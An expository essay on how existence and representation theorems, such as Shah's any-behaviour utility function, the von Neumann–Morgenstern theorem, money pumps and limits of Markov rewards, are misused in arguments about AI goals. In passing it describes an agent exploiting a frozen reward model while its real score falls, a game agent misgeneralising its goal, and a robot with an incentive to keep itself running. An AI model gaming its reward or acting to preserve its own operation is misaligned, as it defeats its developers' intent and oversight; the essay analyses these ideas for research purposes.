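# When existence and representation theorems mislead arguments about AI goals

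## What an existence theorem proves and what it leaves open

Many predictions about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will want start from a theorem that something exists, such as a list of numbers that ranks outcomes in the order a system chooses them, or a setting of a neural network's internal numbers that makes the network compute a given function. From this, people conclude that future AI systems will have goals of some particular kind. People rarely dispute the theorems, but the conclusions depend on further steps that the theorems do not cover. An example from school algebra shows what those steps are.

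An existence theorem proves that at least one object of some kind exists. It leaves open whether any given process will produce that object. A representation theorem proves that anything meeting certain conditions fits a description of a certain form. For any finite set of points on a graph, no two on the same vertical line, some polynomial (a sum of powers of x, each multiplied by a fixed number) passes through them all. This fact illustrates both kinds of theorem.

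Suppose a gardener measures a seedling on five successive days and finds heights of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres. The polynomial p(x) = 2x fits all five measurements. So does

q(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5),

because the long product equals zero on each of the five days. On day six p gives 12 centimetres and q gives 132. If the gardener multiplies the product by a constant c, the forecast for day six becomes 12 + 120c. So for any height one cares to name, some polynomial fits the past perfectly and forecasts that height for tomorrow.

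A stricter theorem does give a single answer, because exactly one polynomial of degree four or less passes through five such points, and here it is 2x. But the limit on the degree is the gardener's assumption and doesn't follow from the measurements. The limit also doesn't make the forecast true, since the same formula predicts that the seedling will be 7.3 metres tall after a year. Nothing in the plant corresponds to either polynomial; its heights result from its cells dividing and stretching.

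### A robot carrying coffee

The terms used to discuss goals come mostly from decision theory. For an office robot that takes coffee from the kitchen to a desk, a state describes the world at one moment, such as the robot in the corridor with the cup upright and the coffee hot. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to some time, so it includes every turn the robot took. Two different trips that end in the same state must get the same score if we score only final states, but we can rank either one higher for any reason if we score histories. The robot's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

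A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Let hot coffee on the desk have utility 10, lukewarm coffee 8 and spilt coffee 0. The short route crosses a wet floor and ends in hot coffee with probability 0.8 and a spill with probability 0.2. The long route ends in lukewarm coffee with probability 0.95 and a spill with probability 0.05. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

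- short route: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- long route: 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.6

A robot that maximises expected utility takes the short route. If the utility of a spill drops to −5, the expected utilities become 7 for the short route and 7.35 for the long one, so the same robot takes the long route.

A reward function also assigns numbers, but to steps of behaviour. The engineers might train the robot with a reward of +10 on the step when the cup reaches the desk and −1 for every collision. An observer can also infer a reward function from what the robot does.

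Calling a system goal-directed is a stronger claim. It means that the system chooses actions because of the outcomes they lead to, and changes those actions when the route to the outcomes changes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a thermostat, which fails this test because it keeps a room warm only while the machinery around it stays the same. If its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it calls for more cooling whenever the temperature drops, which lowers the temperature further.

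According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a representation theorem in decision theory lists some axioms and shows that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy them, then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles in exactly the person's order. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the historic example. Preferences that can be represented this way are called coherent. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Philosophers disagree about what the numbers stand for. Psychological realists hold that utility corresponds to a real quantity, such as strength of desire. Formalists hold that it is merely a convenient way to write preferences down. On the as-if reading, which applies the formalist position to machines, a utility or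 reward function describes what a system does and need not correspond to anything inside it.

### How a network comes to compute one function and not another

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have up to trillions. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each weight, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats, often a very large number of times. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that the network earns more reward. The reward acts on the weights during training, but this does not mean that the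 finished system seeks reward. Levine warns that it often does not, especially when conditions in use differ from those in training.

The expressivity of a network is the range of functions that some setting of its weights can compute. It can be proved that a network can compute a function by choosing the weights by hand. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, builds a "hat", a function that rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at a chosen point a and falls back to 0. With a single input, its formula is max(0, 1 − |x − a|). The network uses a common type of neuron that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Two of these neurons compute |x − a| as max(0, x − a) + max(0, a − x), and a third of the same type subtracts the result from 1. The proof specifies the weights explicitly and uses no data, loss or gradient descent.

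Learnability is the separate question of whether a given training method finds a function with a realistic amount of data and computation. For forty years, training has worked better in practice than theory can guarantee. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) quotes Rumelhart and colleagues, who concluded from their early work on training networks with several layers that they could not guarantee a solution to every solvable problem, but that their method found one in virtually every case. The 2026 paper reports much the same for its own, quite different method. This long record of success is good evidence that training tends to reach some solution, but it is not evidence about which solution it reaches.

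A great many generalisations are usually consistent with the same data. Levine cites a result similar to the polynomial theorem, that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. Eleven weights would be enough to fit the gardener's five measurements, or any other five. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) adds that at least one of the generalisations consistent with the training data gets every new case wrong.

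When several solutions fit the training data equally well, which one a network reaches depends on inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who used it for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than agreement with the training examples. Inductive bias affects how much data a network needs. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) mentions that convolutional networks, whose design suits images, learn to classify pictures from fewer examples than plain layered networks do. Expressivity cannot explain such differences. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that histograms, like neural networks, have the universal approximation property, but nobody expects a histogram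 to generalise as a modern network does.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that even if training prefers simple solutions, as the gardener prefers 2x to q, no existing theorem shows that those solutions will predict well. Classical learning theory connects simplicity with prediction, but for whole classes of functions. If a class has limited capacity, which means roughly that its members cannot fit just any data, then with enough examples the error on those examples is probably close to the error on new ones. Large networks have so much capacity that this guarantee is too weak to be informative. No comparable theorem shows that a simple individual function, picked from an enormous class, will predict well. The classical guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Day six lay outside the gardener's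 measurements, and an AI system at work will meet situations that its training did not contain.

### The chain from a theorem to a goal

An argument that goes all the way from a theorem to a goal inside a trained AI system has to establish five things:

1. A representation exists: some utility function, reward function or setting of weights fits.
2. It is the only one that fits, or nearly so.
3. It predicts behaviour in new situations.
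4. Something in the system corresponds to it.
5. Training reaches it.

An existence theorem shows that a representation exists, but uniqueness is harder to establish than the standard theorems suggest. A goal is identifiable when the available evidence fixes it, up to differences that do not matter for the question asked. Choices alone often fail to fix a goal because a change in the beliefs attributed to an agent can be offset by a change in the utilities. If an observer knows neither what the coffee robot believes nor what it values, a 20% chance of a spill worth −5 contributes −1 to the expected utility of the short route, and so does a 50% chance of a spill worth −2. Similarly, an 80% chance of hot coffee worth 10 contributes 8, as does a 50% chance of hot coffee worth 16. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, shows how to make such exchanges across all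 of an agent's preferences without changing any of them, provided that the value of a result may depend on the circumstances in which it comes about. A theorem's "unique" probability function is unique relative to a rule for combining probabilities with utilities, much as the gardener's 2x was unique relative to a limit on degree.

More evidence can narrow the range of models that fit an agent's behaviour. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent whose utility function the observer already knows. In a simple case, the agent picks one of two treatments, and a hidden variable decides which of them works. The observer gradually raises the probability that the variable takes one of its two values. An agent that chooses well will switch treatments when their expected utilities are equal, and the observer can use that switching point to calculate the effects that the agent's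 choices imply for each treatment. If the observer can make a wide enough range of interventions and the agent always chooses optimally, the behaviour determines a unique causal model of everything in the agent's surroundings that affects its utility, except in a few degenerate cases. The theorem leaves open whether the agent represents that model internally.

A goal can fit an agent's training without predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. In an experiment that Levine treats as the standard example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well. The agent learned to go right, which became clear when the coin was somewhere else. Levine lists as open even a one-dimensional version of the problem, which asks how likely a small network, starting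 from random weights, is to learn "go right". For linear policies, a proof shows that the answer depends on how the designer encodes the inputs and not on the random start. For nonlinear networks of finite width, the question was still open when Levine wrote in September 2026.

Few arguments need the whole chain. Someone who wants to forecast an AI system's behavior needs only a representation that predicts it, whatever is inside the machine. If one utility function predicted that behavior correctly in every situation, and the behavior was alarming, it would not be reassuring that the system only acts as if it were maximizing that function. Rival representations are not a problem either, as long as they agree about the case at hand. Someone who hopes to find a goal in a network's weights and edit it does need the representation to correspond to something inside the network. If the system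 already exists, one can examine what training produced instead of arguing about what it would produce. Negative results establish more about training than positive ones do, because if no setting of the weights computes a function, it follows without any extra premise that no training method will find such a setting.

People draw opposite conclusions from existence and representation theorems. For any behaviour, one can construct a utility function over histories that the behaviour maximises, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) both cite this as a limit on what utility functions can tell us. Coherence theorems, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, are used to support a more worrying argument that advanced AI will consistently do whatever makes its favoured outcomes more likely. Grace (2021) sets out this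 argument step by step in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) counts the theorems as contested evidence for goal-directed AI. Results about inferring reward functions from behaviour encourage the hope that machines can learn what people want, while researchers who fit utility functions to language models' choices conclude that the models have values of their own. Universal approximation suggests a reassuring argument that, since some network computes the behaviour its developers want, training can produce it. But networks that can represent so many behaviours can also run an internal search for ways to meet an objective, which may not be the one their developers had in mind. Counting arguments start from the many goals that would all produce good behaviour in training and conclude that an AI system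 will probably end up with a goal its developers didn't intend.

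## The utility function that makes any behaviour optimal

Whatever a system does, it takes one line to write down a utility function that its behaviour maximises. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known version in a 2018 post. Take any deterministic policy, meaning one that always gives the same action after the same history. Write h for the history so far and a for the next action, and let

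U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system receives this number at every step, and its total utility is the sum. Over a run of T steps, no policy can total more than T, because no step contributes more than 1. The original policy receives 1 at every step, however the world responds, so it achieves the maximum of T. A policy that departs from it after some history that could arise receives less on average.

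For a policy that chooses at random, the utility function changes slightly to give 1 to every action the policy might take. The random policy is then optimal, but so is any other policy that sticks to those actions, including one that takes the same action every time. A coin toss never has higher expected utility than both of its outcomes, because its expected utility is an average of theirs.

### Earlier versions and a gap in the proof

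Daniel Dewey had the same idea in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey had shown that agents built to maximise a reward signal share a characteristic pattern of behaviour, and wanted a similar result for agents that maximise a utility function of their whole history. The obstacle was that every agent maximises some such function, so these agents have no pattern in common. To prove this, Dewey gave utility 1 to any history in which every action matches the agent's own rule, and 0 to all other histories.

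One critic compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. A machine that really used Dewey's function would first have to work out what the original agent would do. It would then label that action with a 1 and choose it because of the label, but these last two steps make no difference to what the machine does.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, used a version of the construction to justify a hope. Their proposal was to train a model of what a user wants from the user's feedback, and then to train an agent to earn reward from that model. They hoped that this would deal with every problem that comes from giving an agent the wrong incentives. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If H is not empty, they argued, there is a reward function whose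 optimal policies all stay within H, for example one that pays the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. (Strictly, some policy must also be able to stay within H whatever the world does.)

Leike and colleagues did not conclude from this that training would succeed. The reward model also needs enough capacity to represent such a function, and it has to learn the function from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly. The agent's behaviour then has to end up close enough to H. An Atari experiment they reproduce shows that training can fail even when a correct reward function exists, in this case the game's own score. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the model rose while its real score in the game plummeted.

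One of the paper's authors also replied to Shah's post, pointing out that the proof assumes every run lasts equally long and can fail if the robot's actions affect when the run ends. Suppose a robot's policy is to press its own off switch at step one and, if it is still running, to stand still for the rest of a ten-step run. Following the policy scores 1, and then the run ends. A robot that leaves the switch alone loses that point but scores nine by standing still for the remaining steps, so the policy does not maximise U. The problem is fixed if U gives 1 at a step only when every action so far has matched the policy, because a single deviation then rules out any later points. Shah accepted the point. He had assumed runs that never end, for which either version works. Dewey's all-or-nothing function does not have this problem.

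### A robot that twitches and a robot that heads for a door

In this example, a robot arm can twitch (T) or stay still (S) at each of three steps. A timer wired to its motor makes it twitch, stay still, then twitch, whatever else happens. The eight possible action sequences score as follows under the three versions of the construction.

| Sequence | Shah: a point for each matching step | Repaired: a point for each step before the first mismatch | Dewey: a point for a perfect match |
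|---|---|---|---|
| T S T | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| T S S | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| T T T | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| S S T | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| T T S | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S S S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S T T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S T S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the robot's own sequence scores 3 under Shah's function. If the timer had produced S T S instead, the same method would have ranked S T S highest and T S T lowest. The robot therefore maximises expected utility perfectly even though it isn't trying to do anything.

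The function contains as much information as the policy. Anyone who has the function can recover the policy by looking up which action scores 1 after each history, and anyone who has the policy can fill in the function. Over three steps without sensors, the robot has to act after 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so seven yes-or-no entries are enough for either. With a two-reading sensor and ten steps, the number of entries is 349,525. By step 134 it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰. Ordinary utility functions are useful because they are much shorter than the list of choices they summarise. A ranking of 100 outcomes, for instance, settles all 4,950 choices between two of them. Since no machine could store the full table for a long run, any real system has to follow some shorter rule, and some tests of agency therefore depend on whether a simple goal accounts for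 what a system does.

The table doesn't predict behaviour in a situation that nobody has entered in it. Someone who has watched the arm twitch, stay still and twitch again can fill in step four to make either twitching or staying still optimal. Both versions of the table make everything observed so far optimal, just as the gardener's two polynomials fitted the same five days.

A robot starts at cell 1 of a ten-cell corridor and rolls right until it reaches a door at cell 6. An observer might attribute to it a utility function that depends only on where it is, and that is higher the sooner it gets to cell 6. If someone carries the robot to cell 9, this function predicts that it will go left, which it has never done before. If someone blocks the corridor, the function predicts a detour, if the robot can find one. Attributing a goal to the robot is informative because the robot could fail to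 act as predicted. The coin-collecting agent in the video game would have failed a test of this kind, because it kept going right when the coin was elsewhere. No behaviour, however, could count against the claim that the timer-driven arm maximises its own table.

Even if a robot's utility function is plainly about twitching, we may not know whether the robot would act to keep itself running, which is what matters for safety. Suppose it twitches at every step, and its battery lasts 100 steps of a 1,000-step run. If its utility is the number of twitches, it should skip one twitch to plug itself into a charger, since it would then get 999 twitches instead of 100. It might also try to protect the charger. But suppose instead that each twitch counts for a third as much as the one before. All later twitches together are then worth 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 of the present one, so the robot should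 never skip a twitch for the sake of later ones. When no charger is within reach, both functions make constant twitching optimal, so observing the robot there cannot show which function it has, or whether it is just a motor connected to a timer.

### How finely to describe an outcome

The construction works because U takes the whole history as its input. It can fail if U takes a coarser description of outcomes. Suppose that every twitch returns the arm to its resting position, so that the robot is in the same state before each step, and that utility depends only on the state and the action. If a twitch is worth x and a step of stillness is worth y, the sequence T S T totals 2x + y. Three twitches total more if x is larger than y, and three steps of stillness total more if y is larger. If x and y are equal, all eight sequences tie, so T S T is optimal but so is every other sequence. The construction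 works again if the state includes a clock, because the function can then reward twitching at steps one and three and stillness at step two.

The philosopher James Dreier made a similar point about people in *Rational preference* (1996). One of the axioms of decision theory requires preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers soup to salad and salad to stew must prefer soup to stew. A diner who picks soup over salad on Monday, salad over stew on Tuesday, and stew over soup on Wednesday seems to violate this axiom. But the diner can say that Monday's soup and Wednesday's soup are different options, because they come on different days, and because one is soup instead of salad and the other is soup instead of stew. Described this finely, no option appears twice, so the choices no longer form a circle. The axiom still applies to preferences such as one between soup-instead-of-salad and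 stew-instead-of-soup, but nobody can face that choice, so no behaviour could reveal the preference. Dreier concluded that people's choices alone can't prove that their preferences are intransitive.

Dreier's remedy, roughly, is to ask the diner whether the day or the rest of the menu changed how they thought of the soup. If not, the soup was the same option each time and the choices were inconsistent. This gives the axiom content, but it relies on evidence other than choices. One could do something comparable with a robot by checking which differences its controller registers. If the controller has no information about the date or the other options, we cannot use those details to redescribe its circular choices as consistent.

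For the same reason, Dreier thought it misleading to treat decision theory as advice to maximise expected utility. People who violate the axioms have no utility function to maximise, and those who satisfy them are already maximising theirs. People can succeed or fail at satisfying the axioms, but the axioms rule something out only after someone has settled what the options are.

### Tasks that no state-based reward captures

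Reinforcement learning researchers usually decide in advance what the reward can depend on. They use a Markov reward function, which depends on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on anything earlier. Under that restriction, the slogan that everything maximises something is false.

A weaker version of the claim still holds when rewards must be Markov. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that chooses its actions by the current state alone is optimal for some Markov reward. One can give a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state, which is Shah's construction with states in place of histories. So the restriction to Markov rewards matters when behaviour depends on memory that the state does not contain, as with the arm that has no clock, or when the task involves more than a single policy.

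*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks of this richer kind, such as a set of acceptable policies that should all score higher than every other policy. It proves that some of these tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. The state is the robot's position, and the four acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right.

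The difficulty is easiest to see if the robot may start anywhere. Suppose a reward function makes all four policies optimal. Each of the four moves is then a best move in every cell, because one of the optimal policies makes it there. A robot that zigzags therefore also earns the maximum, even though the task was meant to exclude zigzagging. Letting the four policies earn different amounts doesn't help. Any of them that fell short of the maximum could do better by changing its move in a single cell, and the resulting unacceptable policy would outscore an acceptable one. Letting the reward depend on the previous move solves the problem, since a reward of 1 for repeating that move makes exactly the straight-line behaviours optimal.

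Some of the tasks that no reward can express are less interesting. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one that requires a higher value for one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, so no reward can separate them. But not all the failures are contrived. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no Markov reward could express some of the sets. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward function that expresses the task or reports that none exists. So the claim that a Markov reward captures a task can be false, and a computer can check it for a small, fully specified environment.

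Another of their theorems shows that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single function works in all of them. This matters for prediction because finding a reward that fits a system's behaviour in one environment does not guarantee that any reward of the same form fits its behaviour in all the others.

Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard by requiring the reward function to rank all policies in the right order. Training rarely finds the best policy in complicated environments, so they argue that the reward function must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. They find that for almost all tasks in three large classes, no Markov reward function meets this standard.

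In the first class, an agent has several objectives, such as speed and cleanliness for a robot that mops floors. A single Markov reward can combine them only as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express a rule like "maximise whichever score is worse" or "be as fast as possible once cleanliness reaches a certain level". If each action adds to only one of the scores, the right choice may depend on the robot's scores so far, which the current state may not include.

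Risk aversion is also a problem for rewards assigned to separate steps. Many people would prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. A utility function over whole histories can easily express this preference. If utility is the square root of total earnings, the safe policy has an expected utility of about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But rewards for separate steps are added together, and Skalse and Abate prove that such sums generally cannot reproduce a curved function of the total.

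The last class concerns what an agent could have done. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires that certain options stay open, so an agent can violate it without ever trying to go back. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards typically cannot express such requirements either.

How severe the limits are depends on which functions one allows. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some reward characterises that set if rewards may have several components instead of one. A claim that a system maximises something therefore means little until one knows the form of the function, what it takes as input, and whether it has to make the behaviour merely optimal, uniquely optimal, or correctly ranked against all the alternatives.

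### What this rules out in arguments about AI

The construction shows that a capable AI system won't necessarily pursue goals just because it can be described as maximising expected utility. The twitching arm fits that description as well as any superintelligence could. Every other system fits it too, including a thermostat, so fitting it isn't enough to make a system dangerous.

The same problem defeats the common warning that a powerful system could cause a catastrophe if its utility function is even slightly wrong. The warning is plausible when the error affects a whole plan, as when the robot's function specifies the wrong door to reach. But changing a single entry in the arm's table from 0 to 1 only allows one twitch when the arm should have stayed still. The warning assumes that the utility function belongs to the small, special set that describes goals, and no theorem shows that it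 must.

None of this is evidence that AI systems will lack goals. Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems. He also expected a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. One can imagine an intelligent machine that has an excellent model of the world but never uses it to decide what to do. Hardly anyone would want to build such a machine, but that does not follow from the axioms of preference. The argument that AI is dangerous needs an additional premise, that the system will have goals for how the world turns out. Critics of Shah's post reply that training produces such goals because it rewards results.

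## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the money pump

Shah's function can fit any behaviour because it treats every history as a separate outcome. Decision theorists usually fix a list of outcomes and then ask how an agent ranks them and the gambles among them. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if the ranking satisfies four axioms, one number per outcome is enough to reproduce it. The theorem doesn't establish two further claims made by many people who worry about AI: that an agent without such numbers is liable to throw away things it values, and that a sufficiently capable AI system will therefore act as if it had such numbers.

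### Four axioms and the utility of a cherry

A lottery gives each outcome some probability, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise. The axioms are conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, it is indifferent.
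- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.

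According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. Any other function with this property has the form v = au + b, where a is positive.

Suppose an agent prefers apples to cherries and cherries to bananas. We can choose the zero point and the unit, so let an apple have utility 1 and a banana utility 0. The agent must choose between a cherry and a gamble that gives an apple with probability p and a banana otherwise. It takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and the cherry when p is close to 0, and the axioms ensure that it is indifferent at exactly one value in between. If that value is 0.6, the utility of a cherry is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

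This one measurement also predicts choices the agent hasn't yet faced. In a lottery with equal chances of a cherry and an apple, independence lets us replace the cherry with the gamble that the agent likes equally well. The lottery is then as good as a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 80% chance of an apple and a 20% chance of a banana, so the agent should prefer it to a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of a banana. We can reduce every lottery over the three fruits to a chance of an apple in this way, which is the main idea of the proof.

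If we set the apple at 100 and the banana at 20 instead, the cherry is at 68. The two lotteries just compared then score 84 and 80, so their order is the same. We can't conclude that the agent enjoys a cherry 60% as much as an apple, since on the new scale the figure would be 68%. The ratio between differences stays the same. On both scales, the step from banana to cherry is one and a half times the step from cherry to apple.

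### How to lose a penny on a slice of pizza

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent would satisfy its axioms. The usual explanation is that agents who violate them can lose money and get nothing in return. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), using the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza.

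1. The waiter offers to change it to pineapple for a penny, and the diner pays.
2. The waiter then offers onion instead, free of charge, and the diner accepts.
3. The waiter offers mushroom instead of onion, also free, and the diner accepts again.

The diner ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. Keeping the mushroom slice dominates what the diner did, because one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

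The pump works only if the mushroom slice at the end is the same option as the one at the start, which Dreier's diner from the previous section could deny. The diner must also take each offer without thinking about the next one. A diner who knew all the offers in advance could stop at pineapple, since accepting onion leads straight back to mushroom. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate pumps for agents who plan ahead.

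Yudkowsky also gives a money pump for violations of independence, based on an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that eliminates the prize half the time. No utility function allows both preferences, because if $0 has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, the first requires 0.9 × u($5 million) to be less than 1 and the second requires it to be more than 1.

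To exploit this, someone shows you a switch set to the certain million. A coin toss will decide whether you get nothing or whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss you face the second pair of gambles, so you pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands in your favour, you face the first pair, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. Again, a person who foresaw this would leave the switch alone and save both pennies, but would have to settle for a gamble they like less.

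Yudkowsky concludes from examples like these that if an agent isn't using dominated strategies, we can view it as maximising expected utility. He describes the examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, which he says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration.

### What the cited theorems prove

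In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems cited for this conclusion and found that none supports it. The argument needs a theorem showing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem involves no trades or losses. Leonard Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences instead of taking the probabilities as given, but it also shows only that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility.

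Dutch book results do involve guaranteed losses. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell any number of three types of ticket. The first costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains. The second costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the match is cancelled, but is refunded if it doesn't rain. The third costs 20 cents and pays $1 if it rains and the match is cancelled. That price is too low, because the first two prices imply 42 cents (60% of 70 cents). A customer can guarantee the bookmaker a loss by selling the bookmaker ten tickets of each of the first two types and buying ten of the third.

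- If it stays dry, the customer keeps $6 from the rain tickets and loses the $2 spent on the last type, for a profit of $4.
- If it rains and the match goes ahead, the customer has taken in $13, spent $2 and pays out $10, for a profit of $1.
- If it rains and the match is cancelled, the customer pays out another $10 but also collects $10, so the profit is again $1.

In a Dutch book, the bookmaker loses whatever happens because the bookmaker's probabilities are faulty. As Thornley notes, Dutch book results don't constrain preferences. An agent with perfect probabilities could still have preferences that no utility function represents.

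Wald's theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose you are going for a walk and it may rain. Taking an umbrella gives you a utility of 6 in any weather. Taking nothing gives 0 in rain and 10 if it stays dry. Taking a heavy tarpaulin gives 5 in rain and 3 if it stays dry, so the umbrella dominates it. Taking the umbrella maximises expected utility if the chance of rain is above 40%, and taking nothing does so if it is below. The tarpaulin is never best, whatever the chance of rain. Wald's theorem generalises this result. If the alternatives include policies that choose at random, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to the circumstances. But the theorem takes the utilities as given and supplies only the probabilities, so it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

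Several readers objected that nobody had meant the term "coherence theorem" so narrowly. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the AI safety website Arbital, uses the term for theorems about dominated strategies, but also for any result that maps an agent with certain consistency properties onto a mathematical structure. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem qualifies under that definition. One commenter compared Thornley's title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions might not hold. Thornley replied that people can use the term as they like, but that under the broad definition the theorems no longer support the conclusion about AI. This reply seems right. The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't identify a theorem that supports that conclusion.

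Money pumps might still fill the gap, though they are arguments with their own assumptions, not theorems. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends each of the four axioms with such arguments. According to Thornley, the arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume completeness, so the dispute depends on whether an agent can safely have incomplete preferences.

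### An egg, an album and a dollar

Completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent always has to choose something, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life.

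Such a person has no utility function. Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a dollar taken away, and B the album. If a utility function represented these preferences, B would have the same utility as both A and A−, because the person has no preference between B and either of them. A and A− would then have equal utility, but A must have a higher utility because the person prefers it to A−.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for this case. The agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A−. It might accept both swaps, because it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−. It would then have A− when it could have kept A. But unlike the diner, this agent has no preference that leads it to make either swap.

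Thornley proposes that such agents never take an option worse than one they have already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B therefore refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A− to B.

The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent gave up X for a choice between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. So the agent gave up X for a choice between two worse options, which it wouldn't have done if it had looked ahead. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. If an agent without that knowledge loses out, its ignorance may be to blame rather than its preferences.

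Gustafsson would object to the rule because it depends on the past. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. An agent that holds B then has no reason to refuse A−, whatever it gave up earlier. But the sequence that ends in A− is irrational, so the mistake must have been giving up A. Gustafsson uses this principle to construct a pump in which incomplete preferences force the agent to lose. Thornley replies that an argument about AI needs a different premise, a prediction that the choices of advanced systems will not depend on which options they passed up earlier. There is little reason to believe this prediction, since a system could easily record what it has turned down and would benefit from doing so.

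### Petersen's theorems and the problem of the committee

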